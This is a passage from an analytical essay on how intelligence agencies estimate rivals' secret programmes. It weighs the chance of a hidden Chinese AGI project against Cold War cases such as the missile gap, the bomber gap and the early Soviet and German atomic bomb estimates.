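A secret AI project can look the same as other secret military work. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a newsletter article reposted by the blogger bedwards, suggests that a 1,500-acre military complex in Beijing could conceal a huge AI data centre. The complex shows signs of underground construction, and its official purpose would explain the heavy security. The same would be true of an underground command centre, so this is hardly evidence of an AI project. The lack of a visible data centre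 isn't strong evidence against one either, since it could be underground.

The more likely a search is to detect a secret project, the more reassuring it is when the search finds nothing. Suppose an intelligence service thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a secret project. In 1,000 such situations, a project would exist in 100. If the service can detect 70% of secret projects, it would find 70 and miss 30. It would find nothing in the other 930 situations, and a project would exist in 30 of those, or about 3%.

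If it can detect only 20% of projects, it misses 80. It now finds nothing in 980 situations, 80 of which contain a project, so the chance is still just over 8%. The search has barely changed the estimate. In general, with a prior probability p and a detection chance d, the probability that a project exists after an unsuccessful search is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Chance of a project before the search | Chance of detecting it | Chance of a project after finding nothing |
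|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |

Two officials can read the same report of a search that found nothing and reasonably disagree. One who started at 50% and trusts the search ends up at 23%, still above the other's starting point of 10%.

The detection chance is usually the least reliable number in the calculation, and it depends on the size of the project. Satellites might have a 70% chance of finding a site with 100,000 chips and a 20% chance of finding one with 5,000. A search that found nothing could therefore make the larger site much less likely while leaving the smaller one about as likely as before. A second search helps if it could catch what the first one missed. If two independent searches, each with a 70% chance of success, both found nothing, the 10% estimate would fall to 1%. If both relied on satellite images and the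 project was underground, the second would add nothing.

The formula also assumes that the service never raises a false alarm. If it mistakes something innocent for a secret project 5% of the time, then in the first example it will raise 70 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so a positive finding would mean only a 61% chance that the project was real.

### Confidence levels and public judgements

Intelligence agencies report how likely something is separately from how confident they are in that judgement. Under the American agencies' writing standards, "probably" means a 55–80% chance and "almost certainly" means 95–99%. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might also estimate a 50% chance that a rival has a secret AI project, but have low confidence in that estimate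 because one good source could change it sharply.

U.S. intelligence agencies have published little about how far ahead or behind China is in AI. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. Its AI section describes how China is using its talent, data and government money to spread the technology at home and abroad. The section does not estimate China's lag in months, give a confidence level, or address whether Beijing is trying to build an AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

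Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies are more careful to state the odds, writing, for example, that Chinese officials "probably fear" that a planned American missile shield will make Washington readier to attack. The AI judgement is also harder to use because "leader" could mean the country with the best model or the one that uses AI most widely. The 2030 aim had already appeared in the previous year's assessment, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. Recorded Future (2025), a private intelligence company, did offer a forecast, judging China "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States on that schedule.

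The public assessment covers the whole world in a few dozen pages and uses information available up to 14 March 2026. The agencies may have told officials much more in secret, but the public assessment is not evidence that China is either close to automated AI research or far from it.

### What Beijing is trying to do

A country's capability, or what it could do, is separate from its intention, or what it wants to do. Chips and engineers take years to accumulate, but a government can change its plans in a week. A country might have enough compute for a secret project but use it all to run factories and chatbots, or it might badly want such a project but lack the chips.

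Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. The evidence includes China's 2017 national AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative, which both emphasise uses such as manufacturing, health care and government services. Chan acknowledges that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI. But Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

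Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagree. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, they write that China and the United States are racing to build AGI and that China's national government shares this goal with its companies. They describe state-funded institutes in Wuhan that are connecting AI to factories, public services and a "social simulator", a virtual society meant to contain millions of people. The institutes' leaders hope that AI will become more general by learning from this activity. Greg Levesque, whose company Strider Technologies sells intelligence about such programmes, went further, saying of the Chinese that "they view this as an existential race", according to George Washington University.

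Wuhan fits both accounts. Its city-wide programme to put AI into industry and government is the kind of wide application that Chan describes, even if the scientists running it hope for something bigger. The city's AI Computing Center had 400 petaflops in September 2024, roughly what 400 H100s provide and far too little to compete with American developers by building ever larger language models. If the programme is a serious attempt at AGI, it depends on the different route that Hannas and colleagues describe, which nobody has shown to work.

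Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but Hannas and colleagues reported in 2022 that Chinese documents generally used it for more broadly capable AI, whether below or above human ability. The term's use in an official plan is therefore weak evidence that Beijing wants a machine to match or replace its scientists.

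Chan's account fits the published plans better. But Chan attributes China's priorities partly to its shortage of chips and money, which may ease. The testimony dates from April 2026, before METR's findings about Anthropic. If Chinese leaders read that automated research had doubled an American company's pace, they could concentrate the country's chips in one project. That would be better evidence of their intentions than another speech about AI leadership. A Chinese company could also reach AGI first without the government having asked for it.

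American analysts also have to avoid mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as they do. Analysts who regard AGI as the main prize may assume that Beijing must be pursuing it in secret, and treat every new data centre as confirmation. The same habit can also lead them to underestimate a rival. If they believe that only giant language models can lead to general AI, they may ignore brain-inspired research and the other approaches that the Georgetown researchers track. But they can also overcorrect by giving those approaches too much weight. The Chinese systems that have surprised Americans so far have been language models, built with methods that American developers understood well.

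### Hiding strength and faking it

A government with a strong secret model has good reasons to keep quiet, because a rival that learned about it might speed up its own work, tighten export controls or try to steal the model. A company that had used smuggled chips would have an extra reason to hide how much compute it had. A government with a weak programme may want to look strong to deter an attack or win prestige, as Khrushchev did when he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles.

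The engineer Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, argued in a 2020 essay in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* that AI makes this kind of bluff unusually easy. In the Cold War, a new warship could visit a foreign port, where anyone could see that it existed. AI is software, and people watching a demonstration can't easily tell whether hidden human operators are doing the work. Companies had already used this trick. People had posed as chatbots that scheduled appointments, and call-centre workers had typed transcripts that customers thought came from AI. A state that did the same could lead its rivals to spend heavily on copying an ability that nobody had, or on defending themselves against it.

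Cummings wrote before ChatGPT and thought the AI of the time was much weaker than its reputation. That judgement is out of date, but the point about verification still applies to internal models. Bluffing is much harder when anyone can download a model's weights and test it. To check an internal model, outsiders would want to set new problems and see it solve more of them in an hour than a room full of experts could. Even then, the host might secretly be passing the questions to an American model.

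The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that US officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether the AI tools Chinese companies were marketing for military intelligence posed a genuine threat. They did see the growing number of these tools as a sign that Beijing wanted to project strength. Americans can also have reasons to exaggerate China's progress. An AI company that wants fewer rules, or an agency that wants a larger budget, benefits when China appears to be close behind.

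### The surprise at DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, the company reported that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. American technology shares fell sharply, and commentators talked of a new "Sputnik moment". The Washington Times (2025) later reported that R1's arrival had surprised even OpenAI.

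Much of what made the models good was already public. V3 was largely an improved version of V2, which DeepSeek had described in a paper in the spring of 2024. DeepSeek had invented only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed in V3. It released a public preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and V3 came out several weeks before the panic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a later analysis that found that extending existing trends would have predicted the model's performance.

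An analyst still might not have been able to name DeepSeek as the company to watch. A trend can indicate roughly when someone will build a model of a certain quality, but not who will build it. Many Chinese companies were publishing papers and releasing models in 2024, and most of them did not go on to cause a stock market drop. The important clues are much easier to pick out afterwards. The number of chips DeepSeek owned and the full cost of its research were not public, and people still argue about both.

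In December 2024, a forecaster might reasonably have predicted that a Chinese company would probably match o1 within a few months, and that DeepSeek was among the most likely to do it. That forecast required no secret intelligence and would have spared officials most of the shock. They lacked a team whose job was to make such forecasts and then test the models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the first American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what it had built. It compared the episode to 2023, when Huawei surprised American officials by selling a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than they had expected.

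Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA, admitted in July 2025 that the intelligence agencies had not monitored technological and economic targets well enough in the past, according to The Washington Times. CAISI did not publish its first evaluation of DeepSeek until that September, eight months after R1's release.

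## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies spent four years crediting it with far more long-range missiles than it had. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", but the United States was the country with more missiles. People surprised by DeepSeek R1 had made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival.

### Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts

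In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October a rocket of the same type, which American analysts called the SS-6, put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Meanwhile, American rockets were exploding on the launch pad.

The United States relied on bombers kept at a limited number of known bases. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, which President Eisenhower had commissioned, finished a secret report that the press was soon discussing. The journalist Fred Kaplan described the committee's main fear at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians. In a "year of maximum danger", which Kaplan recalled as 1961, Soviet missiles might destroy so many bombers on the ground that the United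 States could not hit back in strength. Moscow could also use the threat of such an attack as blackmail.

In December the agencies issued a special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement that records dissents. They said the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history declassified in 2011.

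The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The boast convinced specialists as well as newspaper readers. That June two of the CIA's leading missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, wrote a paper that accepted mass production as a fact.

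The historian Timothy Naftali, who has studied the Soviet leadership's records, told the JFK Library audience that Khrushchev was bluffing because he felt weak. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and invest in missiles that would take years to develop, and he needed to hide his weakness until they were ready. The historian John Prados added that Khrushchev had a spy, an American army colonel with access to the National Intelligence Estimates, and so could learn what the Americans believed.

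### The estimates and the dissents

The early forecasts were about what the Soviet Union could do. In August 1958 the agencies judged that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The analysts had chosen these round numbers in advance, and the foreword, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, calls them "arbitrarily-selected quantities".

A year later the CIA assembled a group of missile engineers and officers, the Hyland panel, to re-examine the evidence. The panel had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The agencies then dropped the idea that the Soviets were making a crash effort, though they still expected them to have hundreds of missiles.

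The next table shows how the forecasts changed. All figures are for launchers, the pads from which missiles can be fired. The main figure is the majority estimate, except in August 1960, when the agencies could not agree and the table uses the CIA's estimate. Most of the figures come from Parkinson and Potter, but the August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

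| Date of estimate | Main figure, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | Army and Navy, mid-1961 | Main figure, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of main range | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of main range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
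| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Joined the majority | 75–125 | About 250 | Joined the majority |
| Actual number | 4 | | | 91 | | |

The switch from counting missiles to counting launchers in February 1960 makes the earlier and later forecasts hard to compare. A launcher can fire more than once, and a country also needs missiles for tests and training. In June 1961 the agencies assumed three missiles for every two launchers, plus half as many missiles again for other uses, so 100 launchers would go with at least 225 missiles. The Air Force's 640 launchers for mid-1963 were part of a forecast of 800 missiles, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Comparing one side's missiles with the other side's launchers could therefore show a gap even if the two forces were equal.

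The basis of the estimates had changed too. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress that for the first time it was getting an estimate of what the Soviet Union probably would do. Earlier figures had shown what it could do. The change was an improvement, but senators suspected that the administration had made it so that the missile gap would disappear. Only a year before, Gates's predecessor had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing on 29 January, said that the senators meant to find out why the basis had changed, and they questioned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA.

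The military services disagreed about both the Soviet Union's aims and the size of its missile force. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, believed Moscow wanted decisive superiority over the United States, not just a force that could deter attack. The Army and Navy saw no sign that the Soviets had begun a large deployment.

Each service had something to gain from its view. The Air Force would operate any new American ICBMs, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money, which Kaplan thinks is why few people took their low numbers seriously. Prados pointed out that the CIA also had an interest, because it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the services regarded as theirs. These interests explain why the dispute was so bitter, but not who was right. The Army and Navy's numbers were the closest, even though both services had a reason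 to estimate low.

### How analysts reached the hundreds

The analysts explained their reasoning most fully in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961). They had plenty of evidence about tests. About 80% of Soviet ICBM test flights over three years had succeeded, and the flights were continuing. It seemed natural that a country that kept testing a working missile would deploy it.

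The analysts then estimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union could build. One large factory could make 10 to 15 a month after about 18 months of preparation, for a total of 200 to 300 by mid-1961. Tests and space flights would use some of these, leaving 125 to 200 for military units. The analysts had not found the factory, but they had narrowed the possibilities to a few large plants.

Last, the analysts estimated how many launchers Soviet planners would want. About 50 could hit each of the 25 main American urban areas. About 100 would give a moderate assurance of badly damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, and 300 to 500 could threaten most other military targets that were not heavily protected. The analysts admitted using American standards for how much damage an attacker would want to do. They also had a report that Khrushchev had privately called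 300 missiles enough to "destroy" the United States. They concluded that the Soviet Union was working towards several hundred launchers.

Intelligence officials were open about how much of this was inference. The CIA (1959) wrote in its November estimate that it had given considerable weight to presumed Soviet military requirements because it had so little direct intelligence. The foreword to the February 1960 estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid–1964*, warned that the results were especially sensitive to differences between American assumptions and those of Soviet planners. But a senator who heard the figure "150 launchers" did not learn how it had been derived.

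The reasoning failed because the Soviet leaders had made a choice that the analysts did not know about. In about 1958, they apparently decided to deploy only a handful of SS-6s and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7. The SS-6 was an excellent space rocket, but its size and fuel made it a poor weapon. It weighed around 500,000 pounds, about twice as much as Atlas, the first American ICBM. It had to be moved by rail, and its crew could not leave the super-cold fuel in its tanks for long. The analysts were roughly right that the Soviet Union could build more SS-6s and eventually wanted a large force, but the forecast for mid-1961 was still too high by a factor of 35 to 50.

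There were signs that the estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. Inlow calculated that a programme on the expected scale would need as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody could see them. Parkinson and Potter write that analysts could explain the lack of visible launch sites, because they had photographed so little of the country, but not the lack of visible workers and factories.

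Kaplan suggests that estimates of Soviet missiles came down slowly because nearly everyone in intelligence believed Moscow wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. Forty or fifty missiles could not do that, so accepting such a low number meant rethinking what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. The earlier bomber scare had not forced analysts to do this, because they could explain the low number of bombers by saying that Moscow had switched to missiles.

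### Unphotographed territory

At first, the best evidence came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It photographed the main test ranges well but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might have put missiles. It flew over the country only 24 times. Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of hopes for arms control and Soviet protests.

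Gaps in photographic coverage let each side keep its opinion. In early 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a closely held Air Force list. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and rated four as possible and none as probable. The Army and Navy considered this strong evidence against a large deployment, because the SS-6 needed installations too large to go unnoticed. The Air Force replied that the missiles were in the areas nobody had photographed. Kaplan recalled Air Force slideshows that presented a medieval tower in Siberia as a possible hiding place for an ICBM.

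The two sides disagreed about how likely the search was to detect a large programme, and so about how strongly finding nothing counted as evidence against one. Even before the search, the Air Force thought such a programme more likely because of its beliefs about Soviet aims.

By June 1961 its position had become almost impossible to disprove. It claimed good evidence of deployment in six areas and was studying about 20 more. It wrote in its dissent that if some of these turned out to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them".

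The State Department's intelligence chief made a better argument for a high number. He thought the Soviet Union probably had 75 to 125 launchers, but he wanted the estimate to include the largest force that the evidence could not rule out, which he put at 200. Officials planning for the worst need that figure, but it does harm when people repeat it as a forecast, as they had done with the 1958 figure of 500 missiles.

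Francis Gary Powers's U-2 flight on 1 May 1960 might have ended the dispute early. His task was to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north-west. The Soviet Union was building launchers for the new missile at Yur'ya, and pictures of them would have cast doubt on the assumption of Soviet reliance on the SS-6. A Soviet missile shot Powers down, and the overflights ended. The agencies were still divided in August, when their estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes.

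### Corona and the estimate of September 1961

That same month the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret photographic satellite. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the mission produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, though the pictures were much less sharp. In December another Corona satellite photographed the suspected site at Plesetsk.

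Analysts had other evidence of the new missile. In October 1960 Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying into Tyuratam, followed by three months without a launch. They gradually worked out that an unfamiliar missile had exploded on the pad, killing or injuring hundreds of people. When testing resumed in early 1961, they saw that the Soviet Union was developing a successor to the SS-6.

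In the spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said the large ICBM force Khrushchev claimed hardly existed, although the country would build many missiles in time. He was correct, but he was only one source, and as Naftali noted, officials could always dismiss a human source as a liar or a double agent.

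Corona's pictures from June and July 1961 were harder to dismiss. They helped analysts identify three launch complexes under construction, with simplified pads that matched those for the new missile at the test range. Work on even the most advanced complex had begun only in the autumn of 1959. The pictures also showed that many suspected sites had no missiles.

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), dated 21 September, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and said it would not grow markedly in the coming months. The low end allowed for a few launchers at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, and the high end allowed for some undiscovered complexes. The agencies had good coverage of more than half the territory where deployment was most likely, and they thought a typical new complex had eight launchers.

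A rough calculation shows why half was enough. A force of 200 launchers would fill 25 such complexes. If these were scattered at random and the search had an even chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all 25 would be about one in 33 million. For the Air Force's 50 launchers, or about six complexes, it would be one in 64. The search would miss a single complex half the time. These odds overstate how well the search would work, because Soviet planners could have put every complex in the same unphotographed region. Even so, partial coverage could rule out a large force long before it could rule out a small one.

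The Air Force still dissented. It believed the Soviets had 50 launchers, partly because, in its view, Moscow's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Khrushchev was acting aggressively to make his missiles seem more numerous, and the Air Force took this as evidence that he had many.

Even 10 was too high, as later analysis put the true number at four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Popular accounts usually report this as "four missiles". The Arms Control Association cites a count of two deployed ICBMs at the end of 1960, and the difference may depend on whether the count includes pads at the test range. Figures for American ICBMs in the autumn of 1961 range from about 40 to 57. The first Atlas had become operational in September 1959, four months before its Soviet counterpart, and the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in service than the United States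 during the episode.

### What Kennedy had been told

John F. Kennedy used the phrase "missile gap" as a senator as early as August 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls this cynical and argues that the classified briefings Kennedy received as a candidate had contradicted the claim.

Dulles briefed Kennedy for just over two hours on 23 July 1960 and described the meeting in a letter to Eisenhower. Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that the letter disproves the old story that Kennedy knew nothing of the intelligence before he took office. It doesn't show that Dulles told him there was no gap. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles replied that this was a question for the Defense Department.

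Dulles could not have disproved the gap by quoting the CIA's numbers either. The estimate the agencies issued nine days later put his preferred forecast at 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, far more than the United States would have that year. Kennedy can fairly be blamed for presenting a disputed forecast as certain and preferring the Air Force's figures to what administration officials were telling Congress. In October he was still saying on television that the Soviet Union was "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s.

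Eisenhower found the charge hard to answer because, as the National Park Service writes in its account of the election, he could not cite the U-2 photographs without exposing American spying. Moscow had tracked the flights from the start, so the secrecy mostly kept Americans from knowing about them. The photographs gave Eisenhower good reason to doubt the charge, but Bird and Bird conclude that they never settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. The Park Service therefore goes too far when it writes that they had proved the Soviet shortage.

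### A thousand Minutemen

In February 1961, three weeks into the job, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one it favoured the United States. Kennedy went ahead with the build-up anyway, and within months of taking office he had won two additions to the defence budget that together raised it by more than 15%, according to the publisher's summary of Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004). Preble argues that the administration kept the myth alive to justify a massive expansion. But Kennedy also had other motives, since he had campaigned for stronger conventional forces and Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin in the summer of 1961.

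Minuteman, the new American ICBM, is the clearest case of a decision that outlasted the evidence for it. As Kaplan told it from memory, the White House wanted 600, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted 2,000 and the Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000. McNamara chose 1,000. When Kennedy asked why, McNamara said it was the lowest number he could get the chiefs to accept. He was cancelling other weapons and could not fight the generals on everything. The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

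Kennedy kept asking why the United States needed so many missiles when the Soviet Union had so few. According to Naftali, he was told that Moscow might start a major programme at any time and be ahead four years later. In early 1963 Kennedy also asked more than once for a study of how the missile gap had come about. Naftali suspects that he wanted arguments for cutting the Minuteman order.

The better intelligence had some effect on the programme, since 1,000 missiles was half of what the chiefs had asked for, and Prados believes the discovery helped to hold the number down. But three years of alarming estimates had shaped what the services expected and what Congress would support, so the plans could not be corrected as quickly as the estimate, which took one document.

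### Did the American build-up spur the Soviet one?

Soviet leaders had reasons to be afraid. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence chiefs briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some of them apparently expected that by late 1963 the United States would have a large enough missile advantage for a first strike to succeed. Kennedy didn't necessarily intend one, but the danger the Gaither committee had feared looked more real from Moscow than from Washington.

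After the September estimate, the administration had McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announce in a speech that the United States was ahead. Nobody seems to have considered telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedys had a back channel to him. Naftali found that Khrushchev then told his colleagues that war was possible and that the Americans would now play the game of strength he had been playing. Khrushchev responded by pressuring the United States around the world, and Naftali sees the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the result. The crisis also had other causes, including the secret American campaign to overthrow Cuba's government, which Schwarz emphasises.

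The case that American missiles caused the Soviet build-up is weaker, at least for the first few years. Soviet engineers must have been designing the new missile by 1958, and construction crews started work at Yur'ya in 1959, long before McNamara decided on 1,000 Minutemen. The September 1961 estimate lowered its count of existing launchers but still stated that Moscow wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. Most of the growth from 4 launchers to 91 was therefore under way before Kennedy's programme could have prompted it.

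The cause of the later growth is disputed. Kaplan said that the thousand Minutemen may have driven the Soviet Union to match them, but acknowledged that others think it would have built as many anyway. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the idea that American exaggeration had fed an arms race. He pointed out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since 1961 and that, after overestimating Soviet deployments, the agencies had underestimated them for much longer. This is a fair objection to the view that each side's fear keeps raising the other's spending, but it doesn't show what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had stopped at 600 missiles, or at 200.

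### The case that the fear was reasonable

Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and much of the evidence supports that judgement. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first. It had also carried out a large missile programme of the kind analysts feared, but with shorter-range weapons aimed mainly at Europe. In June 1961 the agencies put that force at 250 to 300 launchers, and the new photographs confirmed this estimate. Analysts who had watched the Soviet Union deploy hundreds of medium-range missiles had grounds to expect it to do the same with ICBMs.

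Waiting for proof was also risky, because the United States might have learned of a large force only as that force became ready. Analysts had found that they often could not judge the size of a large Soviet military programme until a year or two after it began, and an ICBM complex took 18 to 24 months to build. Meanwhile, Khrushchev was acting as if he had the missiles. Naftali asked how a president without good intelligence could safely say that an adversary was bluffing, and survive politically after saying it.

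The strongest reply is that the Army and Navy reached a much better answer from the same evidence. In June 1961, before the decisive Corona pictures, they argued that the missile was too cumbersome and its sites too conspicuous for a large deployment to have escaped notice. Their forecast the previous August, of 50 launchers for mid-1961, was less accurate. Still, a president who read the dissents could have seen that a very small Soviet force was a serious possibility. Eisenhower thought it was, and he resisted the largest demands for new weapons.

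Part of the American programme made sense whichever agency was right. Bombers parked on open airfields would have been vulnerable to 100 Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union would soon have that many. Minuteman missiles used solid fuel, so their crews could launch them within minutes, and they were kept in underground silos. In June 1961 the agencies calculated that the Soviet Union would need several thousand launchers to threaten all the protected missile sites that the United States was planning. Missiles that could survive an attack, along with those on submarines, were a sensible answer to a Soviet force of uncertain size. That argument is a much weaker case for building a thousand of them, because the better each missile was protected, the fewer the United States needed to be sure of hitting back.

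## Other wrong estimates and how well the comparison with AI holds

American officials misjudged rivals' weapons on several other occasions. They overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet and Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb. They also underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s, and expected its first atomic bomb years later than it came. These cases offer precedents both for fearing an "AI gap" with China and for thinking it is a false alarm.

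### Bombers and the German bomb

Before the missile gap, there was a bomber gap. At an air show in 1955, ten of the Soviet Union's new Bison long-range jet bombers circled the reviewing stand in different formations, so Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because part of any air fleet is always out of service, analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons in existence, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

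The agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was rushing to build a fleet that could reach the United States. Their 1957 estimate forecast 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tanker aircraft by 1959. The 1958 estimate cut this to 100 to 150, as the president's son noted in the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 propeller-driven Bear bombers in service.

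The high forecasts rested partly on reasoning about what Soviet leaders ought to want. In March 1956 the agencies judged that Moscow would have to rely mainly on aircraft until at least 1959, and so would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The same document warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which is what it did. Meanwhile the US Air Force used the scare to press for faster production of B-52s and eventually received almost 750 of them.

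The German case had larger consequences. Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, joined because they feared Germany would get one first. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, describe the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments minister and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

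Belfield and Ruhl accept that the American scientists were right to pursue the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. But they argue that better intelligence could have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons and left the Soviet Union with no American secrets to steal. That is probably true, but underestimating Germany's progress in 1942 could have given Hitler the only atomic bombs in the world.

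American actions after the intelligence improved are harder to defend. By the end of 1944, captured papers had shown American investigators that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton calls the intelligence work against Germany "immensely successful" and credits its central control under General Leslie Groves, who also ran the Manhattan Project. As with the Minuteman missiles, the project continued after the estimate was corrected. It cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

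### Stalin's bomb

On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA's analysts repeated their view that the country would most probably have one in mid-1953.

The forecast had become more precise and less accurate over time, as Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, shows. In October 1946, with very little evidence, the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they were calling mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely one. Others were further off. Groves had predicted 20 years, according to War on the Rocks. The Nobel prizewinner Arthur Compton said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and might not have a bomb before 1970, as quoted in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*

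The analysts relied heavily on uranium supply, because the Soviet Union could not make a bomb without ore, however good its scientists were. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore and was working with Britain to control foreign supplies and restrict exports of processing equipment. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore of its own.

Then an informant at a chemical plant in East Germany reported shipments that did not fit earlier estimates. By January 1947 the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. The monthly shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. Shipping papers later showed rail cars of the calcium going to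 a Soviet uranium plant.

The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors. But they wrote that the estimated ore reserves could not support such a project, and they trusted that estimate. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. Some Soviet ore was usable even though it contained only 1–2% uranium, compared with at least 50% in the high-grade ore the Americans controlled.

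The analysts also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project, assuming that the Soviets had reached the point the Americans had reached in December 1942 and would continue at the American pace. But the Soviets had spies in the American project and German scientists working for them, and they already knew that a bomb would work. The CIA also tracked the wrong material, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. It followed Soviet production of heavy water, one of two materials that can control a plutonium reactor, although the Soviets had decided to use the other, graphite.

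Afterwards the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, denied that the agency had been surprised and said its estimate was off by a "few months", according to the National Security Archive. That is nearly fair for the earliest date in the estimate, which was ten months too late, but the date the analysts had called most probable was almost four years too late. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

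### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

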